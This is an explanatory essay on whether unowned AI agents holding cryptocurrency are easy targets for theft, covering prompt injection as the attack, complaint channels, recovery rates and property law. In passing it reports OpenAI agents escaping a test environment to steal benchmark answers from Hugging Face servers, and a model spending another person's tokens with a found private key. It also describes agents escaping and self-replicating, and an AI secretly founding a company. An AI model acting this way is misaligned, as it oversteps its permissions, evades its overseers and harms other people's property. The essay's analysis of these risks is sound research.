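# Unowned AI agents as targets for theft and fraud

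## The argument that an unowned agent is an easy target

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading web pages, running code, placing orders or making payments, and carries them out through other software. Nearly every agent works for somebody, but an unowned agent has no identifiable person who owns it, answers for it or can make claims on its behalf. Such an agent may still have money, and if someone steals it, the theft has no identifiable human victim.

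A hypothetical agent trades on small price differences between cryptocurrency exchanges. It runs on a rented server and keeps $2,000 in a cryptocurrency account as trading capital and to pay its bills. On an ordinary day it takes in $40. The man who set it up died last spring without telling anyone about it. The agent is still trading and paying for its server every month, so the server company has no reason to investigate.

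### How an agent comes to have no owner

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about an imaginary technical standard for bequeathing agents, points out that an agent can lose its owner in ways other than death. The owner can lose the keys that give access to the agent, or can be an online organization whose members stop voting. The agent's payments continue as before, and the public record of its transactions doesn't show when it lost its owner.

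Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, suggests in a 2026 essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional that other agents could escape while a company is training or testing them, or after it has put them to commercial use. Ball also reports meeting people, some of them well funded, who intend to release self-supporting agents on purpose, as performance art or because they believe computation alone can never be unsafe. Pearson's August 2026 essay, *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describes another case, in which a shell company owns the agent on paper but offers no real defendant. According to Pearson, some platforms already let people create agents with no activity logs, no off switch and a cryptocurrency balance.

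An unowned agent need not be rogue. A rogue agent acts outside the control of any person or organization entitled to direct it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, where they stole the answers to a benchmark. They were rogue, but as Ball notes, they ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout, and OpenAI remained answerable for them. By contrast, an agent that its maker deliberately released, and that keeps to the lawful work its maker designed it for, is unowned but has not escaped anyone's control.

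The term "self-sovereign agent" comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They mean a persistent AI system that acquires and spends the resources it needs to keep running, without ongoing human participation. Their definition requires four properties:

- operational independence: the system performs tasks without real-time human oversight;
- resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor;
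- persistence: it can move or copy itself between hosts, so that no single actor can easily shut it down;
- adaptive capability: it changes its strategies or tools when conditions change.

The dead man's trading agent has the first two, but it runs on one server, and anyone who switches off that server shuts down the agent. The first two are probably enough for a thief's purposes.

### Money without a bank

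Banks have to check who their customers are, and an agent has no identity papers. This is a practical obstacle as well as a legal one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, cites tests in which models rented cloud servers and wrote self-spreading programs but struggled with identity verification.

Cryptocurrency networks require no such check. Their accounts, called wallets, are kept on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. A secret number called the private key controls each wallet, and the network will carry out a transfer signed by anyone who has the key. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that a user needs only a matching pair of keys, one public and one private, to obtain an address. Some people leave their private keys with a company, in a custodial wallet,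 but regulators often require those companies to check identities too. An unowned agent would therefore hold its own key.

An unowned agent would probably keep much of its balance in a stablecoin, a token pegged to a currency such as the dollar, because other cryptocurrencies swing in price and its bills are in dollars. A stablecoin's issuer can often freeze the tokens. Qu and colleagues list model providers and cloud services that already accept cryptocurrency, so the agent would have places to spend its money.

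Whether the agent can keep paying is a matter of arithmetic. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least equals its operating cost over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Inference is the cost of running the language model. Tools are outside services such as data feeds, cloud is the rented server and storage, transactions are the fees for moving cryptocurrency, and retries are the money wasted on failed attempts. Suppose the trading agent spends $24 a day on inference, which fits the roughly one dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues quote for one cheap system. If it also spends $4 on tools, $3 on the server, $2 on fees and $2 on retries, its costs total $35, and revenue of $40 leaves a net income of $5 a day. The formula has no term for theft, so even an agent that satisfies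 it comfortably can go broke if it is robbed.

It is unclear how many agents could meet even this condition. Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, saw only limited evidence that agents could support themselves over long periods. Ball, writing after the Hugging Face break-in, thinks the best current systems may well already have all four self-sovereign capabilities. One partial example is Spore.fun, launched in 2024. Hu and Fangting describe its agents as holding their own wallets and issuing tokens to pay their running costs.

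### The argument in steps

A thief who wants the trading agent's $2,000 can try to get hold of its private key or get the agent to sign the transfer itself. The usual way to get the agent to sign is prompt injection, which means planting text where a language model will read it, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the technique as "machines social engineering other machines". A trading agent is badly exposed to it because the agent makes payments based on what it reads, so a sentence on a web page can end up steering a payment. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), discussing the first cryptocurrency agents of 2023, traces the danger to the way they connected web pages, price feeds and other outside material directly to the signing of transfers.

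The argument that such an agent is an easy target then goes like this:

1. A thief can take the agent's money irreversibly.
2. The agent has no recourse, meaning no way to recover the loss or have the taker punished.
3. A thief can recognize the agent by its behavior.
4. Attempts are cheap.
5. Therefore thieves take more from unowned agents than honest trade brings in.

This argument is a conjecture, and each step needs its own evidence. The steps come from writers who were mostly worried about something else, usually the harm that agents might do to people. Nobody has yet documented a population of unowned agents being robbed.

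The first premise has the firmest support. Marino and Juels stress that no one can halt or reverse a transfer once the network has accepted it. Stablecoins are a partial exception, because the issuers of USDC and Tether, two major ones, can freeze selected funds. A theft of stablecoins is final only if the thief swaps them for something else before the issuer acts. Records of how thefts from agents' wallets ended would help test the premise. It would be in serious doubt if issuers regularly froze the money in time, but not if thieves had usually converted it within minutes.

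Recourse also depends on someone alerting the issuer. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* notes that AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, and the law attributes their acts to their owners. With no owner, it is hard to see who would file the complaint. The premise would fail if an exchange, an issuer or a prosecutor acted on a theft that no owner had reported, or if a supposedly unowned agent turned out to have a beneficiary. Qu and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which the agent passes part of its surplus to a wallet it shares with its developer, and they expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear earlier than fully independent ones. Such a developer would lose money if a thief stole the agent's funds and could complain, but would have to admit to having launched the agent.

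The third premise is weaker. Recognition matters because thieves choose their victims, as *Privacy is Fungibility* (2026) shows with a simple model borrowed from Kahn and co-authors. An attempt costs the thief c and succeeds with probability α if the victim has the goods. A thief who steals f gets εf, where ε is less than one. If only one of N − 1 possible victims has the goods and the thief picks at random, the chance of success falls to α/(N − 1). Random theft is therefore profitable only when αεf/(N − 1) exceeds c, while a thief who knows who has the goods needs only αεf to exceed c.

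If the trading agent holds $2,000, ε is 0.9, one attempt in a hundred succeeds and there are 1,000 possible victims, an informed attempt is worth $18 to the thief and a blind one is worth less than two cents. A mark is a victim whom a thief picks because the attempt looks likely to pay. The public ledger provides part of the information needed to pick one, since anyone can read the balances on it.

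The ledger doesn't record names. Marino and Juels think pseudonymous addresses will make it hard to tell agents' activity from people's, though they also recommend that researchers build tools to watch for agents' characteristic "signatures", so they assume some exist. Trading at all hours, or reacting identically to identical prices, might well reveal that a program runs the wallet, but not whether the program has an owner. The dead man's agent trades in the week after his death just as it did in the week before. A thief may not care whether an agent has an owner, but then owned and unowned agents are equally at risk, and the lack of an owner is irrelevant to the argument. The best evidence for the premise would be that thieves, or researchers acting as thieves, could pick out abandoned agents from public records better than chance. Equal rates of theft from owned and unowned agents would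 count against it.

One incident suggests that an AI model can search for a funded wallet with little effort. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model that had been asked to update a cryptocurrency trading app needed tokens to pay fees on a test network and failed to get free ones. According to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* (2026), the model then searched 362 wallet addresses and used a private key to spend another person's tokens. This differs from robbing an unowned agent of real money, because the tokens had no market value and the AI was the taker, not the victim. But it shows a model searching hundreds of wallets as a side task while coding.

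*Privacy is Fungibility*, by contrast, hypothesizes that ledgers are hard enough to attack that opportunistic thefts from individuals are unlikely, and that thieves will more often use social engineering or physical force. Physical force is little use against an AI agent because there is no one to threaten. But prompt injection is close to social engineering, so the objection may apply less to agents than to people. Settling the question would require measuring the cost of an attempt and the share of attempts that succeed against agents holding real balances.

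Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not follow without figures for how fast an agent loses money to theft and how fast it earns it. The trading agent's $2,000 is 400 days of net income, so losing all of it once a year would cost the agent more than it earns, but losing it once in ten years would not. An agent with an empty wallet also cannot pay for its next model call, so it stops until somebody sends it money. The calculation would also be different for agents that copy themselves and spread their funds over many wallets.

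### Thin margins, and who sets the rules

Ball expects honest work to pay such agents badly. He thinks some will take gig jobs on platforms like Upwork, where competition among them may push pay down to what he calls "subsistence". Pearson also expects agents to drive up the price of computing power as they compete for it. An agent that earns almost nothing after expenses needs a very long time to replace a stolen balance, but it also has little to steal, and in the model above a small f can make even an informed attempt not worth making.

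Low wages may also add to the number of thieves, because crime sometimes has high margins. Ball guesses that many self-sovereign agents will commit or facilitate crime, including digital theft. He is very unsure how much crime to expect relative to useful trade, because incentives depend on laws and institutions. In his ecological comparison, institutions determine whether predatory or mutually beneficial strategies predominate. Whether point 5 is true would then depend on the rules, even if the agents and thieves stayed the same.

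Agents might even make the rules themselves. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, a LessWrong essay, presents its stories as parables rather than predictions. In it, some agents post fake jobs, collect the finished work from other agents and disappear without paying. An agent that has lost out twice then proposes a trading platform with reputation records and escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the payment until both sides have done what they agreed to do.

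Ball proposes a system of persistent identifiers that would let lawful agents with no human behind them trade openly, while criminal ones would face blacklisting and frozen assets. That might deter an AI thief that has assets to lose. The system would also let anyone dealing with an agent see that no human is behind it, which a thief would otherwise struggle to find out. Ball discusses these agents as possible criminals and trading partners but does not say whether a registered agent could report a theft.

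## A stolen balance followed through the complaint channels

Suppose a thief takes $5,000 in USDC from each of two victims. One victim, Anna, lives in California and kept her money at Coinbase, a large US cryptocurrency exchange, in an account she opened in her own name through a trading app. The other is an unowned agent that held its own private key and still has $3,000 in a second wallet. Both discover the theft within an hour.

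Anna is a legal person, and she also has a company holding her keys. Many people hold their own keys, and at several of the steps below they would do no better than the agent.

### The exchange

Anna first has to contact the company behind the trading app. Under Coinbase's (2026) terms for accounts opened through outside apps, she can normally bring a dispute to Coinbase only after the app company has failed to resolve it. She should object quickly, because until she does, Coinbase assumes that she authorized any transaction made with her login.

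To open the account, Anna had to be at least 18, live in the United States and pass an identity check. The check can cover her address, date of birth, taxpayer number and government identification, and those records now help her prove she is the customer. The agent could not have passed the check, so it has no account and no customer support to call. Whoever wrote its wallet software never held the key and cannot stop a transfer.

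Reporting the theft may not stop the transfer anyway. If Coinbase suspects fraud, it can cancel a transfer that is still pending, and it can suspend the account of another customer who received the money. It can't reverse a transfer that has already gone out to the blockchain network, so after an hour Anna is probably too late. Coinbase also warns customers that reporting an unauthorized transaction doesn't guarantee a reversal or a refund.

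Anna can still get her account back because the app company controls the logins. Once it accepts that she is Anna, it can give her new ones and shut the thief out. But nobody can reset the agent's private key. If the thief copied it, the thief and the agent both control that wallet permanently, and the agent has to move whatever is left to a new one. It can do that in seconds without anyone's permission, while Anna has to wait for support staff. If the thief instead used prompt injection to make the agent sign the transfer, the key is still safe, but the same trick may work again.

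Anna next makes a formal complaint. She phones Coinbase, then writes to describe the dispute and how she wants it resolved. Coinbase has 45 business days, about nine weeks, to respond before she can go to arbitration or a small claims court. Even if she wins, Coinbase generally limits its liability to the value of the assets in her wallet at the time, and it disclaims all liability if a thief used her stolen login and Coinbase followed its standard security procedures. *Coinbase User Agreement Update*, a summary by the law firm Dilendorf, describes a similar cap and the same 45-day process in Coinbase's main user agreement. The firm has represented victims in more than 130 cryptocurrency theft arbitrations.

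Customers don't always win. Molly White, who writes about cryptocurrency, has documented the case of a Coinbase customer named Spilker. In February 2023, Coinbase refused to reimburse him and blamed his security measures. An arbitrator later found that he had filed his complaint too late. The agent would struggle even to start a case, because the arbitration terms for Base, Coinbase's blockchain network, require a claimant to give a name, telephone number and mailing address.

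Some agents might be trading through a dead owner's exchange account. Such an agent has the owner's login and can give instructions as if it were him. But if it reported a theft and support staff asked for identification, it could lose the rest of the balance. Coinbase may freeze an account when it has information suggesting that the customer has died, and then releases the assets only to a fiduciary or heir with a new account.

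### Regulators and payment law

If Coinbase turns Anna down, she can complain to the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation online, by phone or on paper. An agent could fill in the online form, but it was never a Coinbase customer.

*Article 71* of the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires exchanges and similar companies to let clients complain free of charge, give them a template, keep a record of every complaint and investigate it in a timely and fair manner. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/294* (European Commission, 2025) adds detailed procedures. But MiCA (European Union, 2023) defines a client as "any natural or legal person" who receives the service. An AI agent is neither, so an exchange could delete its complaint unread without breaking this rule.

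The Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives US consumers stronger protection for ordinary bank transfers. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Conflicting Opinions District Court Concludes EFTA and Regulation E Do Not Apply* (2023), a financial institution that receives notice of an unauthorized transfer has ten business days to investigate it. Whether the Act covers cryptocurrency is unsettled. *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (“EFTA”) and Crypto*, a guide from the law firm Dynamis LLP, lists three conditions for coverage: the cryptocurrency must count as "funds", the victim must have held it in an "account", and the account must be for personal, family or household purposes.

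Courts have disagreed about these conditions in cases against a single exchange, Uphold. In *Rider*, the court held that cryptocurrency counts as funds, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. Then, in August 2023, two New York federal judges gave very different answers twelve days apart, according to Dilendorf's *EFTA & Crypto After Uphold*. One, Judge Lewis Liman, held that the Act did not protect a customer who had opened an account primarily for investment. Anna opened hers to trade, so she could easily lose on the same ground.

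The Act probably does not cover people who hold their own keys, so the agent would be no better off at this step if it were human. In *SDNY*, the law professor Adam Levitin (2023) told a reader that the Act does not apply to transfers from a self-hosted wallet, though he thinks it does apply to those from a wallet at an exchange.

### Police, courts and the stablecoin issuer

Anna can also report the theft to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), a complainant is "the individual filing a complaint". People file online, so an agent could probably submit a report too. But an investigator who followed up would find that the complainant was a program, and might doubt that taking its money was a crime.

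Police sometimes protect people who haven't complained. In 2025 the FBI used complaint data to find and warn 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78 percent of whom didn't know they were being cheated. In March 2025 the FBI also got a bank to freeze an account that fraud victims had wired money to. A month later, the freeze helped another bank recall a $6 million wire from an Oregon city office to the same account.

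An unowned agent could get some protection if the thief who robbed it had also robbed people. Circle, the company that issues USDC, can block a whole address but not individual tokens. If Anna's complaint led Circle to block the thief's address, and the agent's $5,000 was also there, the thief would lose both sums. The agent still wouldn't get its money back, but robbing agents would be slightly less profitable.

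A lawsuit requires a plaintiff with legal standing and usually a lawyer, and $5,000 does not buy much of a lawyer's time. For larger sums, a lawsuit can lead a stablecoin issuer to freeze wallets. In March 2026 Circle froze 16 business wallets in connection with a sealed civil case, according to *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets* (2026) by AMLBot, a blockchain-tracing company. Nobody told the affected businesses why. Circle soon unfroze one of the wallets, which held about 131,000 USDC.

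Anna could ask Circle directly, but it would probably send her back to the police or a court. In April 2026 Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said the company could freeze a wallet if the police or a court directed it to, according to Gizmodo's *Circle CEO Addresses Lack of Stablecoin Freezes During Crypto Thefts*. A thief can move USDC in seconds, far faster than a court can issue an order.

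Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, is more flexible and grants some police requests without a court order, according to *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, an investigation by the journalists' consortium ICIJ. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, adds that Tether works with more than 340 law enforcement agencies and often freezes addresses before formal proceedings begin. This would help Anna if she had held Tether's token and found a willing detective, and the agent would need a detective as well.

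Even a successful freeze may not return the money. In August 2025 a Wisconsin court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC that a scammer had taken from a local man, and ICIJ reports that Circle complied immediately. In December a judge ordered the company to help seize the tokens by cancelling them and issuing new ones to the sheriff. Circle replied that it had no technical means to do this. Prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanor, and Circle argued for dismissal. Tether can destroy tokens in a criminal's wallet and issue replacements, and it told the journalists that it had reissued $1.1 billion in tokens.

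Contacting an issuer could also put the agent's remaining $3,000 at risk. According to CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets*, Circle reserves the right to freeze USDC at any address it decides, in its sole discretion, may be linked to illegal activity. An anonymous program that lists its own wallets and asks for a freeze on somebody else's could look suspicious. Circle's policy on blocking addresses is narrower than that right, so Circle might well ignore the message. But if it did block the agent, it would want formal confirmation that the reason for the block no longer applied, and the agent has nobody to supply that.

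### How much human victims get back

The agent's handicap matters less if Anna rarely gets her money back either. The FBI received 181,565 complaints involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with losses of $11.4 billion, but it does not publish a recovery rate for them. It does publish one for its Financial Fraud Kill Chain, in which it asks financial institutions to freeze stolen money. In 2025 this process froze $679 million of $1.16 billion, or 58 percent.

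That figure is probably of little use for estimating Anna's chances. The FBI started the process in only 3,900 incidents, in a year when it received just over a million complaints of all kinds. The average attempted theft in those incidents was about $298,000, and the FBI describes the process mainly in terms of bank accounts and wire transfers.

Companies that trace stolen cryptocurrency report much lower recovery rates. Global Ledger, one such company, counts the incidents in which victims recovered funds. The news site ChainCatcher cites data from two blockchain security companies, SlowMist and PeckShield. Digital Today's *Binance says 2025 illicit crypto recovery rate 11 percent* reports an estimate for illicit transactions of all kinds by the research arm of Binance, a large exchange.

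| Source | Period | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Ledger | First half of 2025 | Stolen value returned, 119 incidents | 4.6% |
| Global Ledger | First half of 2026 | Stolen value returned, 224 incidents | 10.86% |
| ChainCatcher | 2025 | Stolen cryptocurrency recovered or frozen | 8.3–13.2% |
| Digital Today | 2025 | Illicit transaction volume seized or frozen | About 11% |

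Binance's figure depends heavily on one case involving about $15 billion in bitcoin. ChainCatcher reports that Binance put the overall rate at about 55 times that of traditional finance, and at about 10 times without that case. If 11 percent is 55 times the traditional rate, the rate without the case is only about 2 percent. Some of the other figures also count frozen money, which, as the Wisconsin man's case shows, is not the same as money returned to the victim.

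Speed seems to matter a great deal. AMLBot's *Crypto Crime Report 2025-2026* puts the success rate for freezes at about 75 percent, but only when the stolen funds were still in the attacker's hands. An agent could detect a theft and trace the money faster than most people, but it would still need somebody to act on what it found.

At Global Ledger's rates, the average recovery on a $5,000 theft would be between $230 and $543. Anna should expect less, because the average is weighted by value and so mostly reflects large thefts. Victims recovered funds in 4.2 percent of incidents in the first half of 2025 and 7.1 percent a year later, so she will most likely get nothing. On these numbers, having no recourse makes the agent's expected loss at most about 12 percent larger than hers. Like nearly everyone who holds cryptocurrency, the agent is much worse off than a bank customer whose case the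 FBI takes up in time.

Recourse also includes punishment, which might deter thieves from robbing people even when the money isn't recovered, though it is hard to tell how much. The FBI reports about 175 arrests in 2025 from its joint operations with Indian police against call-center fraud, a crime that drew more than 80,000 complaints that year. Each person arrested may have cheated many victims, so the ratio of arrests to complaints understates a professional thief's risk of arrest. Still, someone who steals $5,000 once and converts it quickly probably faces little risk of punishment, whether the victim is a person or an unowned agent.

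Looking for help can lead to a second theft. The FBI received 10,516 complaints in 2025 about recovery scams, in which criminals promise to get a victim's cryptocurrency back and steal more. Victims reported $1.4 billion in losses, though this may include their original losses. Some of the scammers impersonate law firms, and others impersonate IC3, the FBI's complaint center. An agent that searched the web for ways to recover its money would find some of their pages, and if one contained a prompt injection, reading it could be enough for the agent to be robbed again.

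### Nominees, false papers and companies without members

The agent could hire a person to open an exchange account for it. The nominee could pass the identity check, file complaints and go to the police. Coinbase does not allow this without prior written approval, because customers must promise to use their accounts only for themselves. If Coinbase found out, it could close the account. The nominee, rather than the agent, would then normally have 90 days to withdraw the assets, because the nominee is the customer.

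The nominee may also rob the agent. Under Coinbase's terms, title to the assets stays with the customer, so if the nominee withdrew the whole balance, Coinbase would see a customer moving her own money. She would not have to steal a key or trick a model, and she could use account recovery to lock the agent out. Suppose the account holds $5,000, and the agent pays her $50 a month for a job she expects to last two years. She would gain more by taking the balance than by earning the $1,200 in future pay. Most employers could sue or call the police, but the agent hired her because it could not do these things itself.

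If an outsider robbed the account, any refund would go to the nominee, who could keep it. She could also take the money herself and blame a hacker. The agent might limit the damage by leaving only a few hundred dollars in the account, but then her name would protect only that amount. Escrow or a reputation system might keep her honest for a while.

Using a false identity avoids the risk of a dishonest nominee, but the identity is likely to fail when the agent needs it. Coinbase can demand more information at any time, and a disputed theft gives it an obvious reason to check the customer's identity more closely. Forged papers that passed an automated check at registration might fail the closer one, and the agent could then lose access to whatever the thief had left.

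The legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed a more ambitious solution in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC) whose operating agreement commits it to follow the software's decisions. The founder then leaves, and the company carries on with no members. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a response from the perspective of Swiss law, describes the result as de facto legal personhood for the software, with the company owning the system.

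*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) replies to critics who expect judges to find some way of preventing this. In a shorter piece for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and so never act. He also argues that only one jurisdiction needs to permit such companies, because others would generally recognize them. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he says that memberless companies are already possible, but concedes that in law "everything is subject to dispute".

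Some US states have since made it easier to run a company through software. According to *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation*, an essay on AI and company law, Utah, Tennessee and Wyoming had passed laws by June 2025 for companies managed partly by programs on a blockchain. These laws fall short of allowing a company with no members.

If Bayern is right, the company could own the $5,000, sign contracts and sue. As a legal person, it would count as a client under the EU's rules on complaints. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act probably would not protect it, since a company has no personal, family or household purposes. Opening an exchange account could also be awkward, because Coinbase may have to tell its partner banks who owns or controls a company, and nobody would own or control this one.

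Somebody also has to set the company up in advance, so it can't help an agent whose owner died without making plans. A founder who keeps a formal right to change the operating agreement could rewrite it and empty the wallet. Bayern thinks it makes little difference to the company's viability if one person keeps such a right, but the right would greatly increase the risk of theft. Bayern also considers a contract that forbids any such change, but the agent would have to find a lawyer willing to enforce it.

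## Who may take the property of an ownerless agent

An unowned agent cannot sue someone who takes the money it holds, but that doesn't give the taker a right to it. A dead man cannot sue either, but taking furniture from his house is still theft because it now belongs to his heirs. Taking the money is lawful only if nobody else owns it and the taker breaks no other law in getting it.

Both conditions are doubtful for many agents, because the law may recognize an owner whom nobody can identify.

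### Who else has a claim

The dead man's trading agent is the simplest case. His $2,000 passed to his heirs, even though they don't know about it, so a thief who takes it steals from them. If he had no heirs, the state would usually take the money. English law calls such property *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods, and gives it to the Crown. American states have similar rules. But neither the heirs nor the state can collect the money without the private key, and they won't report a theft from a wallet they don't know exists.

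Someone who releases an agent on purpose may have abandoned the money she gave it. Courts generally want evidence that an owner meant to give a thing up, according to Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026). A public announcement that she had destroyed her keys would be good evidence, but only for the money she put in. Whether she also abandoned what customers later paid the agent depends on whether those earnings were ever hers.

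The hosting company's claim is weaker. It can demand payment of unpaid fees, but it doesn't own what its customers keep on its servers, any more than a landlord owns a tenant's furniture.

Earlier victims of the agent may have a stronger claim than any of these. Suppose an agent holds $5,000 in tokens, including $3,000 it made by selling fake concert tickets. A thief who robs the agent is taking $3,000 that should go back to the ticket buyers, and they could lose their claim to it if he then sells the tokens. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule, enacted by 33 American states, under which a qualifying buyer who takes control of certain digital assets takes them free of other people's property claims. New York's version took effect in June 2026. A qualifying buyer has to pay for the asset and act in good faith, so the thief wouldn't qualify, but an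 exchange that bought the tokens from him might.

### The law on computer access

A thief can commit a crime even if nobody owns the money he takes. A US federal statute that Fagan cites, 18 U.S.C. § 1030, punishes people who access a computer without authorization to obtain protected information. Even an ownerless agent runs on a computer that someone owns. If a thief breaks into the trading agent's server and copies its private key, the hosting company is an identifiable victim and probably has lawyers, though it may never notice the break-in.

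Some thefts involve no break-in. If the agent's dead operator accidentally left its wallet key in public code, anyone who finds the key can sign a transfer. Whether that is lawful depends mostly on who owns the money. Prompt injection falls between this and a break-in, because the thief may change only his own web page. A prosecutor could argue that he was operating somebody else's server without permission, but that case is harder to make than one about a stolen password.

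When an AI steals, the authorities need a person or company to hold responsible. Blycha and colleagues report that in November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company had caused or allowed its agents to access other people's computers without authorization. If one unowned agent robbed another, the authorities would have no such company to sue.

### Recent statutes and a pending case

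Several jurisdictions have recently clarified that a cryptocurrency token can be property. English law traditionally divided personal property into physical things and rights enforceable in court, and a token fits neither category well. Under the UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither category. The Act has been in force since December 2, 2025, according to The Sovereign Group's *UK Brings The Property (Digital Assets Etc) Act 2025 Into Force* (2026). It helps anyone who has a claim to an agent's tokens, but it doesn't determine who has a claim.

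Scotland went further in an Act that came into force on July 1, 2026. Under the Act, a person who controls a digital asset is presumed to own it unless somebody shows otherwise. The rules on acquiring physical goods also apply, with control taking the place of possession. SPICe Spotlight's *An Introduction to the Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill* (2025), from the Scottish Parliament's research service, gives the example of an owner who hands over control intending to transfer ownership, which makes the recipient the new owner. A thief doesn't become the owner this way, because nobody intended to transfer ownership.

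The presumption could still help the thief. It applies only to a "person", so an agent holding its own key does not benefit. Once the thief moves the tokens to his own wallet, Scots law presumes that he owns them, because a person now controls them. Anna, the Coinbase customer, could rebut the presumption with her account records, but somebody else would have to rebut it for an unowned agent. The Crown is one candidate, because Scots law has traditionally given abandoned goods to the Crown rather than to the finder, and the Act probably extends that rule to digital assets.

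In Australia, the High Court heard *Poulton v Conrad* on August 13, 2026, and reserved its judgment. Blycha and colleagues explain that the case depends on whether someone can possess this kind of digital asset as they can possess physical goods. If so, an owner could sue a taker for conversion, the civil wrong of treating another person's goods as one's own. This would strengthen the position of heirs and other owners, but an agent would still need an owner to bring the claim.

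A New York lawsuit is the closest thing to a current test of "finders keepers". A pseudonymous plaintiff, Noah Doe, and two companies are asking a court to award them 39,069 inactive bitcoin wallets. Baker McKenzie's *The Lost Bitcoin Litigation* (2026) describes their claim, which relies on New York's lost-property statute. Under that statute, a finder may claim title after reporting the property, trying to locate the owner and hearing nothing within a set period. The plaintiffs say they identified the wallets with an algorithm, reported them to the New York police, sent notices over the bitcoin network and allowed 90 days for a reply.

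Because the defendants in the suit are anonymous, the court let the plaintiffs serve them by sending each address about four cents, with a link to the documents. In October 2025 Galaxy Research reported that somebody had sent messages to 39,423 bitcoin addresses, claiming to have taken "constructive possession" of the coins. Bitcoin Magazine reports that Galaxy later traced the funding of those messages to the address used to pay for serving the court papers.

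The law firm Cahill (2026) filed a brief opposing the claim on behalf of the Digital Chamber, an industry group. Cahill argues that the court has no jurisdiction over wallets whose unknown owners live all over the world, and that the legislature never meant the statute to transfer ownership merely because an asset had been inactive. Inactivity is poor evidence of abandonment. On July 4, 2026, while the suit was pending, a bitcoin address that had sent nothing since August 2011 transferred $1.88 million, according to PYMNTS's *Dormant Bitcoin Address Reawakens During Crypto Lawsuit* (2026).

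Even a win for the plaintiffs would do little to help someone who wants to rob an agent. The trading agent makes payments every day, so an algorithm that looks for dormant wallets would miss it. The statute also doesn't suit a thief who wants to take the money overnight and tell nobody, because a finder is supposed to report the property and wait. A judgment wouldn't give the thief the private key either. And if somebody served notice on an agent, the agent could undermine the claim by moving some money.

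### Fagan's case for capture

Fagan proposes extending two doctrines of existing property law, which already cover things like animals and land, to ownerless autonomous AI. If someone can trace the AI to its creator, he would apply accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of something closely connected to it. For example, a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and interest on a fund belongs to the owner of the fund. If nobody can trace the AI, he would apply first possession, which gives an ownerless thing to whoever first takes control of it.

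In his main example, a company called Parent, Inc. builds a tool, Orphan AI, that searches a patent database for missing inventions that could link existing ones. Orphan AI drafts patents for Parent to file and sells licenses to businesses. Parent has also given it a general instruction to generate profit. Without telling Parent, Orphan AI finds more inventions, sets up a company called Orphan, Inc., and uses them to sell medical diagnostic software. Orphan, Inc. keeps the algorithm secret and makes a lot of money.

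Fagan thinks current law would probably prevent Orphan AI from setting up the company, because corporations need human directors and it is uncertain whether a company without members can last. For the sake of argument, he assumes the law has changed. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent creates without human instructions. Fagan disagrees and would give Orphan, Inc. and all its profits to Parent.

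Fagan compares the case to one in which two owners' materials end up in a single product, which goes to whoever supplied the more valuable part. Orphan AI did most of the later work, but it couldn't have done any of it if Parent hadn't created it. Fagan admits that the doctrine could also favor Orphan. David Hume listed several reasons for treating one part of a compound object as more important, including that the part is more "separate and independent", which describes Orphan, Inc. rather well. Fagan ultimately favors Parent because it would invest less in building useful tools if it couldn't keep what they produced.

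On this view, Orphan, Inc. is a poor target because a thief who emptied its wallet would be stealing from Parent, which could sue. By the same reasoning, a released agent's earnings would probably belong to the person who released it, as long as somebody could trace the agent to her and she hadn't given it up.

Fagan describes three ways for an AI to become untraceable. Its creator can lose track of it, another AI can create it without leaving any identifying information, or a person can design it to be untraceable, perhaps with an anonymous cryptocurrency address for its payments. He would award such an AI to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. He thinks this would quickly put each AI in the hands of someone who can improve it, pay its taxes and answer for the harm it does. Several people might waste effort chasing the same AI, but Fagan accepts that waste if the benefits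 of capture outweigh it.

Fagan makes an exception for an AI confined to servers that only one party uses. Suppose a startup employee builds an AI on the firm's server and leaves, and that AI later creates another one there. Nobody knows where the second AI came from, but it almost certainly came from within the firm because no outsider can reach the server, so Fagan would give it to the firm. If the second AI moved to Amazon's cloud, Amazon would get no similar right, because Amazon did nothing to attract the AI and doesn't control it. The dead man's trading agent runs on a rented server, so it would probably be open to capture if nobody could trace it to him.

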